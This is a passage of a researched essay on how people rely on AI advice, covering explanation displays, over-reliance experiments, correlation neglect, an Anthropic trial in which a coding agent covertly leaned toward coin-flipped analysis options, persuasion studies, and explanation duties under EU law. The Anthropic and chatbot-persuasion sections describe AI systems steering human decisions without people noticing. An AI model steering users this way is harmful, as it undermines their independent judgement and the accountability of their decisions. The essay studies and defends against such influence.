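| Law questions, with expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law questions, with model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
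| Law questions, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The paper's two versions draw different conclusions from the puzzles. The first argues that fluent explanations substantially reduce people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. The revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, says the gap between 16.2% and 37.5% describes only these students, because it was not statistically significant. It also finds that neither explanations nor probabilities improved accuracy on the puzzles significantly more than showing the AI's answer alone.

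The revised reading is safer. The percentages correspond to about 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80, but each 80 comes from only 20 people, so two or three unusually good puzzle-solvers in a group could account for much of the difference.

The law questions gave the opposite result. Students who read the model's explanations did much better than the rest, and better than the 60% they would have scored by copying the AI every time. (The paper gives the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy on these questions. One is probably a copying error, so the accuracy figures are safer to rely on.) Cohen and colleagues suggest this may be because a written argument about another written argument is fairly easy to check, while readers have to turn a description of rotating shapes back into a picture first. But the two tasks also used different models and different sorts of explanation, so the experiment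 can't show which difference mattered.

The first version also warns that ratings of trust and clarity are poor guides to performance, but its own figures only partly support this. The students rated probabilities highest for the puzzles and the model's explanations highest for the law questions, and in each case they were most accurate with the display they rated highest, among those they rated. The stronger evidence comes from the 27 students whose confidence rose while their accuracy did not change. Similarly, Hong and Roth's volunteers became surer of their predictions after reading explanations.

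### Explanations that let the reader check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets the reader verify the answer. In their example, an AI claims that a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. If the AI only says "yes", the person has to solve the maze herself or trust the claim. If it draws the path, she can check it in seconds. She can then accept the answer when the path works and solve the maze herself only when it doesn't, so together they can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

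In many problems like this, finding a solution may take extremely long, but checking one is quick. However, a failed check may not prove the AI's answer wrong. If the AI draws a path that runs through a wall, its explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out.

Most explanations in research on AI advice instead show which factors most influenced the AI's answer, for example by highlighting the words that made a review seem fake. A reader may find those words convincing or dismiss them, but she can't tell from them whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier trials. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three, including Bansal's two, did show it, but the person and AI did just as well without the explanation.

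The split is impressively clean, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were published. They classified written reasons for logic questions as not allowing it, yet those explanations helped Cohen's students most. Fok and Weld also say that checking is a matter of degree and depends on the person and the task as well as the explanation, which makes the rule more believable but harder to refute.

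Under this rule, whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters to someone deciding a single case, because a path through the maze is just as useful however the AI found it. A developer or auditor still needs faithful explanations.

Many important decisions can't be checked the way a drawn path can. A loan officer won't know for years whether an applicant will repay, but she can verify that the income in the recommendation matches the payslip, or that the missed payment belongs to this applicant and not to someone with the same name. A display that puts those facts next to the documents they came from lets her make these checks.

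Whether people catch an AI system's errors also depends on their expertise. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports on research on skin cancer diagnosis in which people without medical training deferred to an AI system even when it was wrong. Clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

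People given AI advice can adopt it, resist it, or decline to answer. In many jobs, declining is the right response to a hard case, because the person can then order another test or ask a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on how AI advice affects this choice.

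Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong. In the first experiment, people without access to the model declined 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a near-repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

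The second experiment's successor added money and a question about confidence. Some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. These are the results:

| | Declined | Right | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI, no money | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI, money | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

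With money at stake, people who had the AI got about 81% of the questions wrong, so they lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without it. The payments made people consult the AI slightly less often (4.93 times out of six, down from 5.44) and get more answers right. But people with the AI still rarely answered "I don't know". Reminding them of the stakes before every question raised the share who did from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% of people without the AI.

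In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the results barely changed. Showing advice only on request is therefore not much of a safeguard, at least when nearly everyone asks for it.

Someone who has found AI answers mostly reliable, and doesn't know what colour a cartoon turtle is, isn't foolish to accept the AI's answer. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly because the advice was wrong, but participants couldn't know that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail. Newer models also got many of the same questions right. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

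Without money at stake, people with the AI gave fewer right answers than people without it, even though they answered more questions. Some of them must have accepted a wrong answer from the model when they knew the right one or could have worked it out. People with the AI were also about two and a half times as confident as people without it.

When a system shows an answer, people tend to stop wondering whether the question has a known answer. If the system is unsure, it may be better for designers to have it show no answer and say why. A visible "refer to a colleague" button can also make declining as easy as agreeing.

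### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between two doctors is less reassuring when they have read the same scan than when they have relied on different tests. People may overlook this when one of the two is an AI system. On 30 November 2026, MIT announced a mathematical framework for this problem. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) illustrates the problem with a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis.

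Suppose a radiologist sees five equally informative signs on a scan. Three suggest that a lump is harmless and two suggest cancer, so she leans towards harmless. The AI has detected only the two signs of cancer, and recommends treating the lump as cancer. Its recommendation adds no new evidence, so the count should stay at three to two. But if she counts it as two more signs of cancer, the count becomes three to four and she changes her mind. Economists call this double counting *correlation neglect*.

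Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, put this into a formula. Someone who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

own evidence + β × AI's evidence

where evidence for one answer counts as positive and evidence for the other as negative. β is her trust in the AI, and β = 1 means that she gives its evidence full weight. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. Advice can make such a person less accurate than she would be alone only if

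λ > 1 − β/2

If a person fully trusts an AI, its advice can do harm only if she already has more than half of its evidence. If she gives the advice half weight, the threshold rises to three quarters, so a bit of distrust protects her. The AI must also have less evidence than she does. For example, if she fully trusts it and already has 90% of its evidence, its advice does harm only if it has less than 80% as much evidence as she does.

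Kong and colleagues recommend withholding the AI's advice when the person does best alone, showing it when the two do better together than either does alone, and automating the decision when the AI does best alone. A strong enough AI does better alone because a person working with it dilutes its good advice with her own mistakes.

In the model, double counting does fairly little harm, although the announcement leads with it. According to the formula, if someone who is right 76% of the time alone gives full weight to an AI that knows nothing she doesn't, her accuracy falls to about 75% at worst. It falls further only if she also trusts the AI too much.

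In the researchers' data, workers lost accuracy mainly because they trusted the AI too little. The researchers analysed 2,199 answers by 315 online workers, who answered a multiple-choice question, saw a response from GPT-4o or from Llama-3.1-8b (a smaller open-weight model), and answered again. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but the workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it should get under the formula. Workers with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, while the model alone scored 88.4%. Workers with Llama were about as accurate as Llama alone. Double counting wasn't the main problem here either, because only an estimated 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with the workers' own, far below the level at which double counting does harm.

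Kong and colleagues then simulated a worker whose trust in the model was better judged. When the worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the simulated worker followed the model 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the real workers, and scored 2.6 points higher. But with Llama, the simulated worker scored 1.4 points lower than the real ones. The real workers could read what the model had written and judge whether it made sense, which seems to have helped more than a better rule about trust.

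The estimate of a quarter also needs some caution. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by running each question up to 50 times and counting how often the model was right. The workers saw only one response and did not have those counts. Some of their apparent distrust may be a lack of information, which a display could supply.

These workers trusted AI too little and Marcoccia's participants trusted it too much, though the two groups may not have behaved very differently. Following an AI in 70% of disagreements is too little if the AI is nearly always right, and far too much if it is nearly always wrong. So advice to trust AI more or less is useless without the system's record on the kind of case at hand. The groups also differed in procedure, because the workers had committed to an answer before they saw the advice and Marcoccia's participants had not.

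One way to reduce the overlap is to change the system rather than the person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a forerunner of the MIT paper, suggests training models on the part of the answer that people's own information doesn't explain. A hospital that can't retrain its model can at least have the display separate information the radiologist has already seen from information she hasn't, such as an older scan from another clinic. Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates come from online workers answering exam questions and may not apply to medicine or hiring.

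### Five ways to display advice

*Calibrated confidence* is stated confidence that matches how often the answers are right. Of 200 answers marked 90%, about 180 should be correct. The best evidence for showing confidence comes from Cohen's puzzles, where students who saw the AI's probabilities had the highest accuracy, although their lead over students who saw only the answer was not significant. On the law questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities scored 47.0%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. Whether showing confidence helps depends on whether it is calibrated, and the percentage a language model writes to describe its own confidence may not be, as with DeepSeek V4 in Lee's study of handwritten answers.

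Designers can also use an AI's confidence to decide when to show advice. Using answers that students had already given, Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI had settled the puzzles on which its top answer was well ahead and left the rest to the students. That is higher than with any display, but they did not test the arrangement in a trial. Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin did test selective advice on people, in a simulated hiring task described in Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind*. They gave some participants recommendations only where a person was likely to be unsure or wrong. Those participants chose more accurately than people who received ordinary predictions or none.

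The best evidence for showing people checkable sources is in Fok and Weld's list. When people answered factual questions with an AI that showed the Wikipedia passage containing its answer, they did better together than either did alone. This works if the passage really is in the source and people trust the source. The citations in the New York lawyers' brief did not meet the first condition.

Showing people reasons for and against an answer could help prevent one-sided persuasion. Groups' success on the card puzzle gives some grounds for hope, but the direct evidence is less encouraging. Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people questions about a long text they hadn't read in full, and gave them written arguments for a right and a wrong answer. Fok and Weld count this trial among the failures. The readers couldn't check the arguments against the text. Two-sided reasons may work better when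 people can consult the whole file, but that needs testing.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's gives them something to compare with the advice. In Cohen's study of 27 students, those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they had been most confident. Keeping an answer out of confidence is useful only if the confidence is justified. The workers in ChatBench, the data set that Kong and colleagues used, also answered first, and they gained 21 points from the advice while still giving it too little weight. Neither study compared people who answered first with people who didn't, so neither shows that answering first improves results. A record of the first answer does help later, when someone needs to separate a person's own reasons from those she adopted from the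 system.

Answering before consulting the AI may not preserve people's skills either. In an MIT Media Lab study, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed the items with a chatbot, and then judged new ones alone, in three sessions over four weeks. Some got worse the more they used the chatbot.

An enforced delay makes people wait before the advice appears, in the hope that they will use the time to think. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested a delay and other ways of making people stop and think. These methods reduced overreliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations, but people rated the most effective ones worst. In a busy clinic, staff will probably look for a way around a delay or use it to read their messages.

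All five have a price, and each tends to fail in its own way:

| Display | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Past cases with known answers, and a new check after every model update | Answers marked 90% are right far less often |
| Checkable sources | Reading time in every case | People accept answers without opening the source |
| Reasons for and against | Twice as much to read, and a weak case that may look as good as a strong one | Adoption falls by as much as resistance rises |
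| Person's view first | A full decision by the person, so the system saves little time | People type anything to get to the advice, or turn down correct advice |
| Enforced delay | With 30 seconds a case, 50 minutes per 100 cases | Wrong advice gets through as often as before |

Some of these methods combine well. A hospital might show doctors the AI system's confidence figure in every case, but ask for their own view only where past cases suggest that the system is unreliable, so that they do the extra work where it is most likely to help.

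### Trying out a display before relying on it

The same display helped with law questions but not with puzzles, so an organisation has to test its own display. The test needs cases with known answers, participants who will use the system (radiologists, for example, rather than students), and random assignment of participants to displays.

A hundred cases are too few. In the invented example, the system was wrong and the doctor right in only ten, so the difference between resisting 4 and resisting 8 rests on ten X-rays per display. If the two displays were equally good, chance alone would still produce a gap that large about one time in six. The hospital can get round this by including extra cases that the system got wrong, as Cohen and colleagues did. It then has to convert the results back to the normal mix of cases. With the shares from the example, the expected score out of 100 is

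60 + 20 × adoption + 10 × resistance

so an adoption of 70% and a resistance of 80% give 82, however many wrong answers the test contained. One drawback is that people who meet a lot of errors in a test may become warier than they will be at work, where errors are rarer.

Measuring resistance also requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice, and asking them to do so changes how they treat that advice. To test a display that won't ask for a first answer in daily use, the hospital can have a separate group of doctors read the same X-rays without any AI. Their accuracy on the cases the system gets wrong shows how often doctors would be right without it. If 70% of unaided doctors get those cases right and only 30% of doctors with the display do, the display is leading some doctors to wrong answers on cases they would have gotten right on their own.

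## Recording what the AI contributed to a human decision

When a doctor accepts an AI system's reading of an X-ray, the decision counts as hers, and she explains it to colleagues, inspectors or a court. Organisations rely on this when they promise that a person reviews every decision. But her explanation may leave out the system's part, and she may not know how large that part was. People in the choice blindness experiments defended choices they hadn't made, and few of the estate agents mentioned the asking price that had influenced their valuations. Something similar happens when professionals work with AI.

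### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published a trial of this in October 2026, in *How AI Agents Shape Experts' Research Judgment Calls*. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that 61 analysts took part, all experienced in causal inference (working out from data whether one thing caused another). Fifty worked with Claude Code, an AI *agent* that writes and runs code to carry out a task in many steps. The other 11 chose to work without an agent.

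The analysts had to advise a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme or stop it. They made four choices, each with two reasonable options: how to measure productivity, which method of comparison to use, whether to estimate the effect for all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme, and how to weight the data. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* gives the example of measuring productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

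For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour (its *lean*). The researchers told the agent to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to give it up if the evidence went against it. They didn't tell the analysts about the leans.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time expected if the agent had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports rates of 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for the choice of farms.

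These percentages are easier to interpret as differences. If analysts match the lean in a share *m* of cases, then switching the lean changes the share who choose a given option by

2m − 1

With *m* at 0.86, on average about 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% chose it when the agent favoured the alternative, a gap of 72 percentage points. An option's own popularity doesn't distort this figure, because the coin flip gave both options the same chance of the agent's support.

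Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. The gap here is 54 points, so stating a view first may have given some protection, but these analysts may simply have held firmer views.

### The final recommendation

The agent's lean had much less effect on the advice the cooperative would receive. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of the analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured something else.

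With only 50 analysts, chance could account for much of that gap. According to the Italian site TecnoAndroid, the researchers tested the effect on the whole range of recommendations, which also included prolonging the programme. They got a p-value of 0.037 without adjustments and 0.069 in their main model, which adjusted for some differences between the analysts. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the lean had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. Both tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only results in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, putting both above 0.05.

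Herdağdelen and colleagues think the effect was weaker because the analysts had numerical results by this stage, and the cooperative had set a threshold of a 3–4% gain in productivity. But those results depended on the earlier choices. If the agent steers an analyst towards a method that puts the gain above the threshold, she can apply the threshold independently and still reach the conclusion the agent leaned towards. Someone who checks only the last step of her work won't see the agent's influence.

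The agent also seems to have been useful. Analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those who didn't. Of the 50 who used it, 3 made a serious methodological error, compared with 6 of the 11 who didn't. That difference in errors is too large to put down to chance, but the analysts who worked without the agent chose to and were less experienced on average, so they might have made more errors anyway.

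### Borrowed arguments

After the task, the analysts explained their choices. In at least one answer, 77% of them used an argument the agent had made, sometimes in almost the same words. Only 15% mentioned that an argument had come from the AI.

Neither the analysts' own sense of who had decided nor their confidence was a good guide to how much the agent had influenced them. 52% thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, but Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others. Analysts who followed the agent closely were about as sure of their conclusions as the rest.

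The omission needn't be dishonest. An analyst who has to explain why she measured harvest per hectare will normally give the argument for it without saying where she first heard it, just as a doctor doesn't cite the textbook every time she gives a reason she learned there. The argument may also justify the choice well. But it doesn't fully explain how she came to make it, and a supervisor who reads it will probably assume that she compared the two methods herself.

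### Were the analysts simply persuaded by good arguments?

TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and sensible argument doesn't mean giving up one's own judgement. Both options were defensible, the agent was instructed not to distort the data, and an analyst who heard a sound case for harvest per hectare wasn't obliged to resist it. Analysts who had stated a view also kept it 40% of the time when the agent disagreed, so they weren't approving everything.

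This is a fair defence of each analyst, and it may well be what happened. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that experts often start without a view and form one as they work. If they hear a good case for only one option, they can adopt its assumptions without giving the alternative much attention. Convenience may have mattered too, because the agent also wrote the code.

But the objection does little to reassure anyone who has to use the analysis. Two equally careful analysts could study the same farms and pick different methods because of a coin flip. Each would give the cooperative a sound argument, and neither report would show that the other method had an equally sound one. If the analysts had weighed both sides and chosen only on the arguments, the coin should have made little difference.

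A larger problem arises when many people use the same model. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that several research teams could reach similar conclusions partly because their AI agents share a preference, and readers would then mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

The size of the effect probably doesn't apply to ordinary work. The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences so they could measure the influence, and they studied one task, one profession and one model. An agent with a weak preference, or none, would have less effect.

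AI agents can favor certain methods without being told to. Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked an AI agent to estimate average effects from survey data. The agent reported effects for individuals on every run in the programming language R, and effects for the whole population when it used Python. Nesta attributes the difference to the most popular software libraries in each language, which have nothing to do with the research question. An analyst who had asked for Python would have had no reason to suspect that the agent had made this choice.

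### People who would rather have asked a human

A professional who distrusts AI may still need to record its influence, because experiments suggest that its advice can sway even people who dislike it. Racurs' *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* describes these experiments, run at City St George's, University of London. More than 1,250 people first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI. With real money at stake, they then made investment decisions, received recommendations from one or the other at random, and could revise their decisions. Most disliked AI and preferred a human adviser, but the AI's advice changed their decisions as much as human advice did.

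The researchers compare this to learning styles, where someone may like watching videos yet learn more from reading. Similarly, people's dislike of AI affects which adviser they would choose, but not what they do with a recommendation once they have it.

In these experiments people couldn't choose their adviser, but at work someone who dislikes AI may avoid consulting it, and then it can't influence her. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), a study with 1,176 participants, included both situations. It reports that people followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's, yet most picked the professional when they were free to choose. So a useful record includes whether a person saw the system's answer and can leave out her opinion of AI.

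Knowing that the adviser is biased doesn't seem to help much either, so a standard line in the file that "AI advice may be biased" probably offers little protection. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants were told it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. In another study, 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with an AI's help, and their views moved towards the AI's. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that warning them about the AI's bias, before or after the task, made no difference.

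People also can't reliably work out afterwards what they would have thought without the advice. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked 767 American participants whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, after showing them a statement by ChatGPT that argued for or against it. The statements influenced participants' judgements even when participants knew a chatbot had written them. But 80% said they would have judged the same way without the statement. The answers people thought they would have given without it also tended to agree with the statement they had read.

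### What to write down, and when

Anyone who wants to know what the AI contributed has to start recording before it contributes anything. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Before seeing the system's answer, write down a provisional decision, the main reason for it and how sure you are.
2. For each choice that could change the outcome, log which options the system raised and which one it argued for. Keep the conversation as well.
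3. In a new conversation, have the system make the best case for the option it argued against.
4. Rerun the part of the work that depends on the choice, with an instruction to favour the other option.

In an invented case, a self-employed man applies for a loan with repayments of £900 a month. Over the last three years he earned an average of £1,800, £2,400 and £3,000 a month. The bank allows repayments of up to a third of income, but doesn't say whether to count the latest year or the average of all three. On the latest year the limit is £1,000, and he gets the loan. On the three-year average of £2,400 it is £800, and he doesn't. The loan officer's log might look like this:

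| Entry | What the officer writes |
|---|---|
| First view, before the AI | Refuse, on the three-year average. Fairly sure. |
| Option the AI raised | Use the latest year only |
| What the AI argued for | The latest year, because his income is rising steadily |
| Best case for the other side | Most of the increase comes from one new client |
| Rerun with the other lean | Limit falls from £1,000 to £800, and the AI recommends refusal |
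| Decision | Offer a smaller loan, with repayments of £800 |

Without the log, she might well have approved the full loan and written "income rising, repayments affordable". That justification would have been reasonable, but it would have hidden that she had changed her mind and that the decision depended on a single choice.

### Which of these steps anyone has tested

Writing down a first view has the most evidence behind it, at least as a way of detecting influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues needed the analysts' early statements to find that 60% of those who met disagreement switched, and the City St George's experiments measured influence by comparing first and final decisions. Whether it prevents influence is much less certain. The Anthropic researchers propose that agents ask for the expert's opinion before recommending anything, but they didn't compare analysts who had to give one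 with analysts who didn't.

The case for logging options and arguments is only an inference from the findings. If 77% of people reuse the agent's arguments and 15% mention the agent, readers need the conversation itself to see where the arguments came from. Coding agents such as Claude Code already save a file of each session, so keeping it takes almost no effort. The person's own log should leave room for choices that nobody listed in advance. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a study by Bertran and colleagues of AI analysts, in which about a third of 1,120 recorded items didn't fit the researchers' list of analytical choices, and one choice missing from the list was enough to change a conclusion.

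Herdağdelen and colleagues recommend having the system present the arguments for both options, but their trial didn't test this. In Parrish's experiment, two-sided arguments didn't help readers, who couldn't check them against the text. The loan officer is in a better position because she can look through the applicant's invoices for the new client. She should still be wary, because the system may make a weak case sound strong when she asks for one.

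Nobody seems to have tested a rerun with the opposite lean as a safeguard for people, although the idea comes directly from the trial's design. It is practical because researchers can replay a coding agent's choices but not a human researcher's, as *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out. They may need to replay only a few, since *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that differences between AI analysts' estimates came mostly from a few choices of method, and that a single choice could account for nearly all of the difference.

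The original decision may still be right even if the rerun gives a different result. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI systems reproduced 579 published findings, tried alternative analyses, and flagged 55 findings as possibly depending on a choice of method. Experts looked closely at ten cases. In nine of them, the alternative was probably less defensible than the original or made only a limited difference to the conclusion. So a person still has to judge whether the alternative was a good one.

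An unchanged result can also be falsely reassuring, since a rerun can't reveal an error that the system makes every time. Nesta's human analysts had found in an earlier analysis that the data violated the method's core assumptions. When Nesta had an agent repeat the analysis, the agent didn't reach that conclusion on any run.

The rerun also shows only that the loan depends on how the officer averages income. It can't show whether the system changed her mind, because she can't forget the first argument and decide again. An organisation can measure the system's influence across its staff by repeating Anthropic's trial on a small scale. It would take closed cases, use a coin toss to choose which option the system favours, and tell staff beforehand that some of the advice will be slanted. If 30 out of 40 staff choices match the option the system favoured, the formula gives an influence of 50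 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27 points either way. With 150 matches out of 200, the margin shrinks to about 12 points.

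## Giving reasons to the person a decision affects

The loan officer's colleagues can see from her log what the AI contributed, but an applicant usually sees only a letter. The applicant needs the letter to check the decision, dispute it, or get a better result next time. Two methods can supply reasons for the letter. *Feature attribution* divides a score among the facts behind it, and a *counterfactual explanation* identifies which different facts would have changed the result.

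### One refusal, explained twice

Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who earns 40 and owes 12 scores 80 − 36 = 44, so the bank refuses her.

Feature attribution requires comparing her with someone, here the average applicant, who earns 45, owes 8 and scores 66, 22 points more than she does. Her income is 5 lower, which lowers her score by 2 × 5 = 10 points, and her debt is 4 higher, which lowers it by 3 × 4 = 12. The attribution is therefore −10 for income and −12 for debt.

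Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the other method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation gives the values that led to a score and the score that other values would have produced, with everything else unchanged. The applicant would have reached a score of 50 with an income of 43 and debts of 12, or with an income of 40 and debts of 10.

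She learns from the attribution that both facts lowered her score and that debt lowered it slightly more. She can't learn from it how close she was to passing, because the 22 points measure her distance from the average applicant, and she missed the pass mark by only 6. The counterfactual shows how close she was and gives her *recourse*, meaning a change she could make that would alter the decision, in this case paying off £2,000.

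Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and change the next one, and they think counterfactuals can do all three. That seems too optimistic about contesting decisions. If a bank tells a rejected applicant only that "an income of £43,000 would have been enough", the applicant wouldn't find out that the bank had got their debts wrong.

Attribution has its own weakness, because the result depends on who the applicant is compared with. Suppose applicants who only just pass earn 37 and owe 8 on average, for a score of 50. Compared with them, our applicant gets +6 for income and −12 for debt. Her income, which was previously a reason for refusal, now counts in her favour, even though her finances and the formula are the same.

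### Why complex models are harder to explain

This formula is easy to explain because an extra £1,000 of income always adds two points, whatever the debt. Suppose the bank also takes 10 points from anyone who both earns less than £42,000 and owes more than £10,000. The applicant now scores 34, and it isn't obvious whether to attribute the penalty to their income or their debt.

We can start from the average applicant and change one fact at a time to match the actual applicant. If income changes first, it lowers the score by 10 points, and debt then lowers it by 22 because the combination triggers the penalty. If debt changes first, it lowers the score by 12 and income lowers it by 20. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, averages over all possible orders, which gives −15 for income and −17 for debt. These add up correctly, but the applicant can't tell from them that the bank penalises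 the combination. With 20 facts instead of two, there are about a million combinations of her values and average ones to score, so software often estimates the result.

Real SHAP explanations look much like this. In a credit example from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), the average score for "good credit" is 0.7, and one applicant's details lower it to 0.32. The score for "bad credit" rises from 0.3 to 0.68, and the system declines the application because the "bad credit" score is higher.

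Other methods divide the score differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which one explanation counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason against. The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets, using eight kinds of model, and found that the explanations often conflicted. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, who in 86% of their responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted that they did not know what to do.

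Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. The data scientists knew this and didn't expect the numbers to match, but they did expect the methods to rank the same facts highest. The danger for an applicant is that a lender can try several methods and send her the reasons least likely to cause trouble.

Retraining a model can also change which facts rank highest as reasons for a decision. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes how to check for this by training the same credit model 100 times from different random starting points and comparing the rankings. A lender can run the same check on its own model before it gives "debt" as the main reason in thousands of letters.

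The penalty also complicates counterfactuals. An income of 43 or debts of 10 would still have been enough, since either change avoids the penalty. But an applicant who reads this might sensibly aim for the middle, by earning 41.5 and owing 11, which scores exactly 50 under the original formula but only 40 under the new one.

Changing one fact about a person often changes others. If she gets her raise by changing employers, and the model also gives lower scores to people in new jobs, the raise may not help. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such changes together, and giving people several different counterfactuals instead of only the smallest change. The smallest change is useless if it is a change she can't make, such as being five years older.

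When a language model makes the decision, the bank has to run each altered application several times, because there is no formula to solve and the model's own account of what would change its decision is unreliable. Even if an income of 43 passes in all 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. The bank may also change the rule while the applicant is saving. If it raises the pass mark to 55, she will need an income of 45.5. A fair letter would state how long the bank will honour its figures.

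### What European law asks for

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. There are exceptions, for example when a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then give her own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

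Many decisions involve more than one company. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated a credit score in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it to agree or refuse a contract. So a credit agency can't avoid these duties just because a bank or shop makes the final decision.

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court found that this didn't let the customer understand how the company had arrived at the score.

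According to the CJEU's press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her only the algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

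According to the extracts from the judgment on datenrecht.ch, a detailed account of every step isn't enough either, and complexity doesn't excuse giving no explanation. But companies don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* points out that they should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The court has now found one in Article 15, and says that right's main purpose in such cases is to let people use their rights under Article 22.

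Our bank could probably comply by sending a short letter with the income and debt figures it used, the formula, the pass mark, and the two changes that would have been enough to pass. A bank that lets a language model decide has a harder task, because the duty concerns the procedure it "actually applied". That seems to rule out giving a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to the industry federation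 Leaseurope. A bank would struggle to explain such a system's role in a decision if it had kept no record of what the system contributed.

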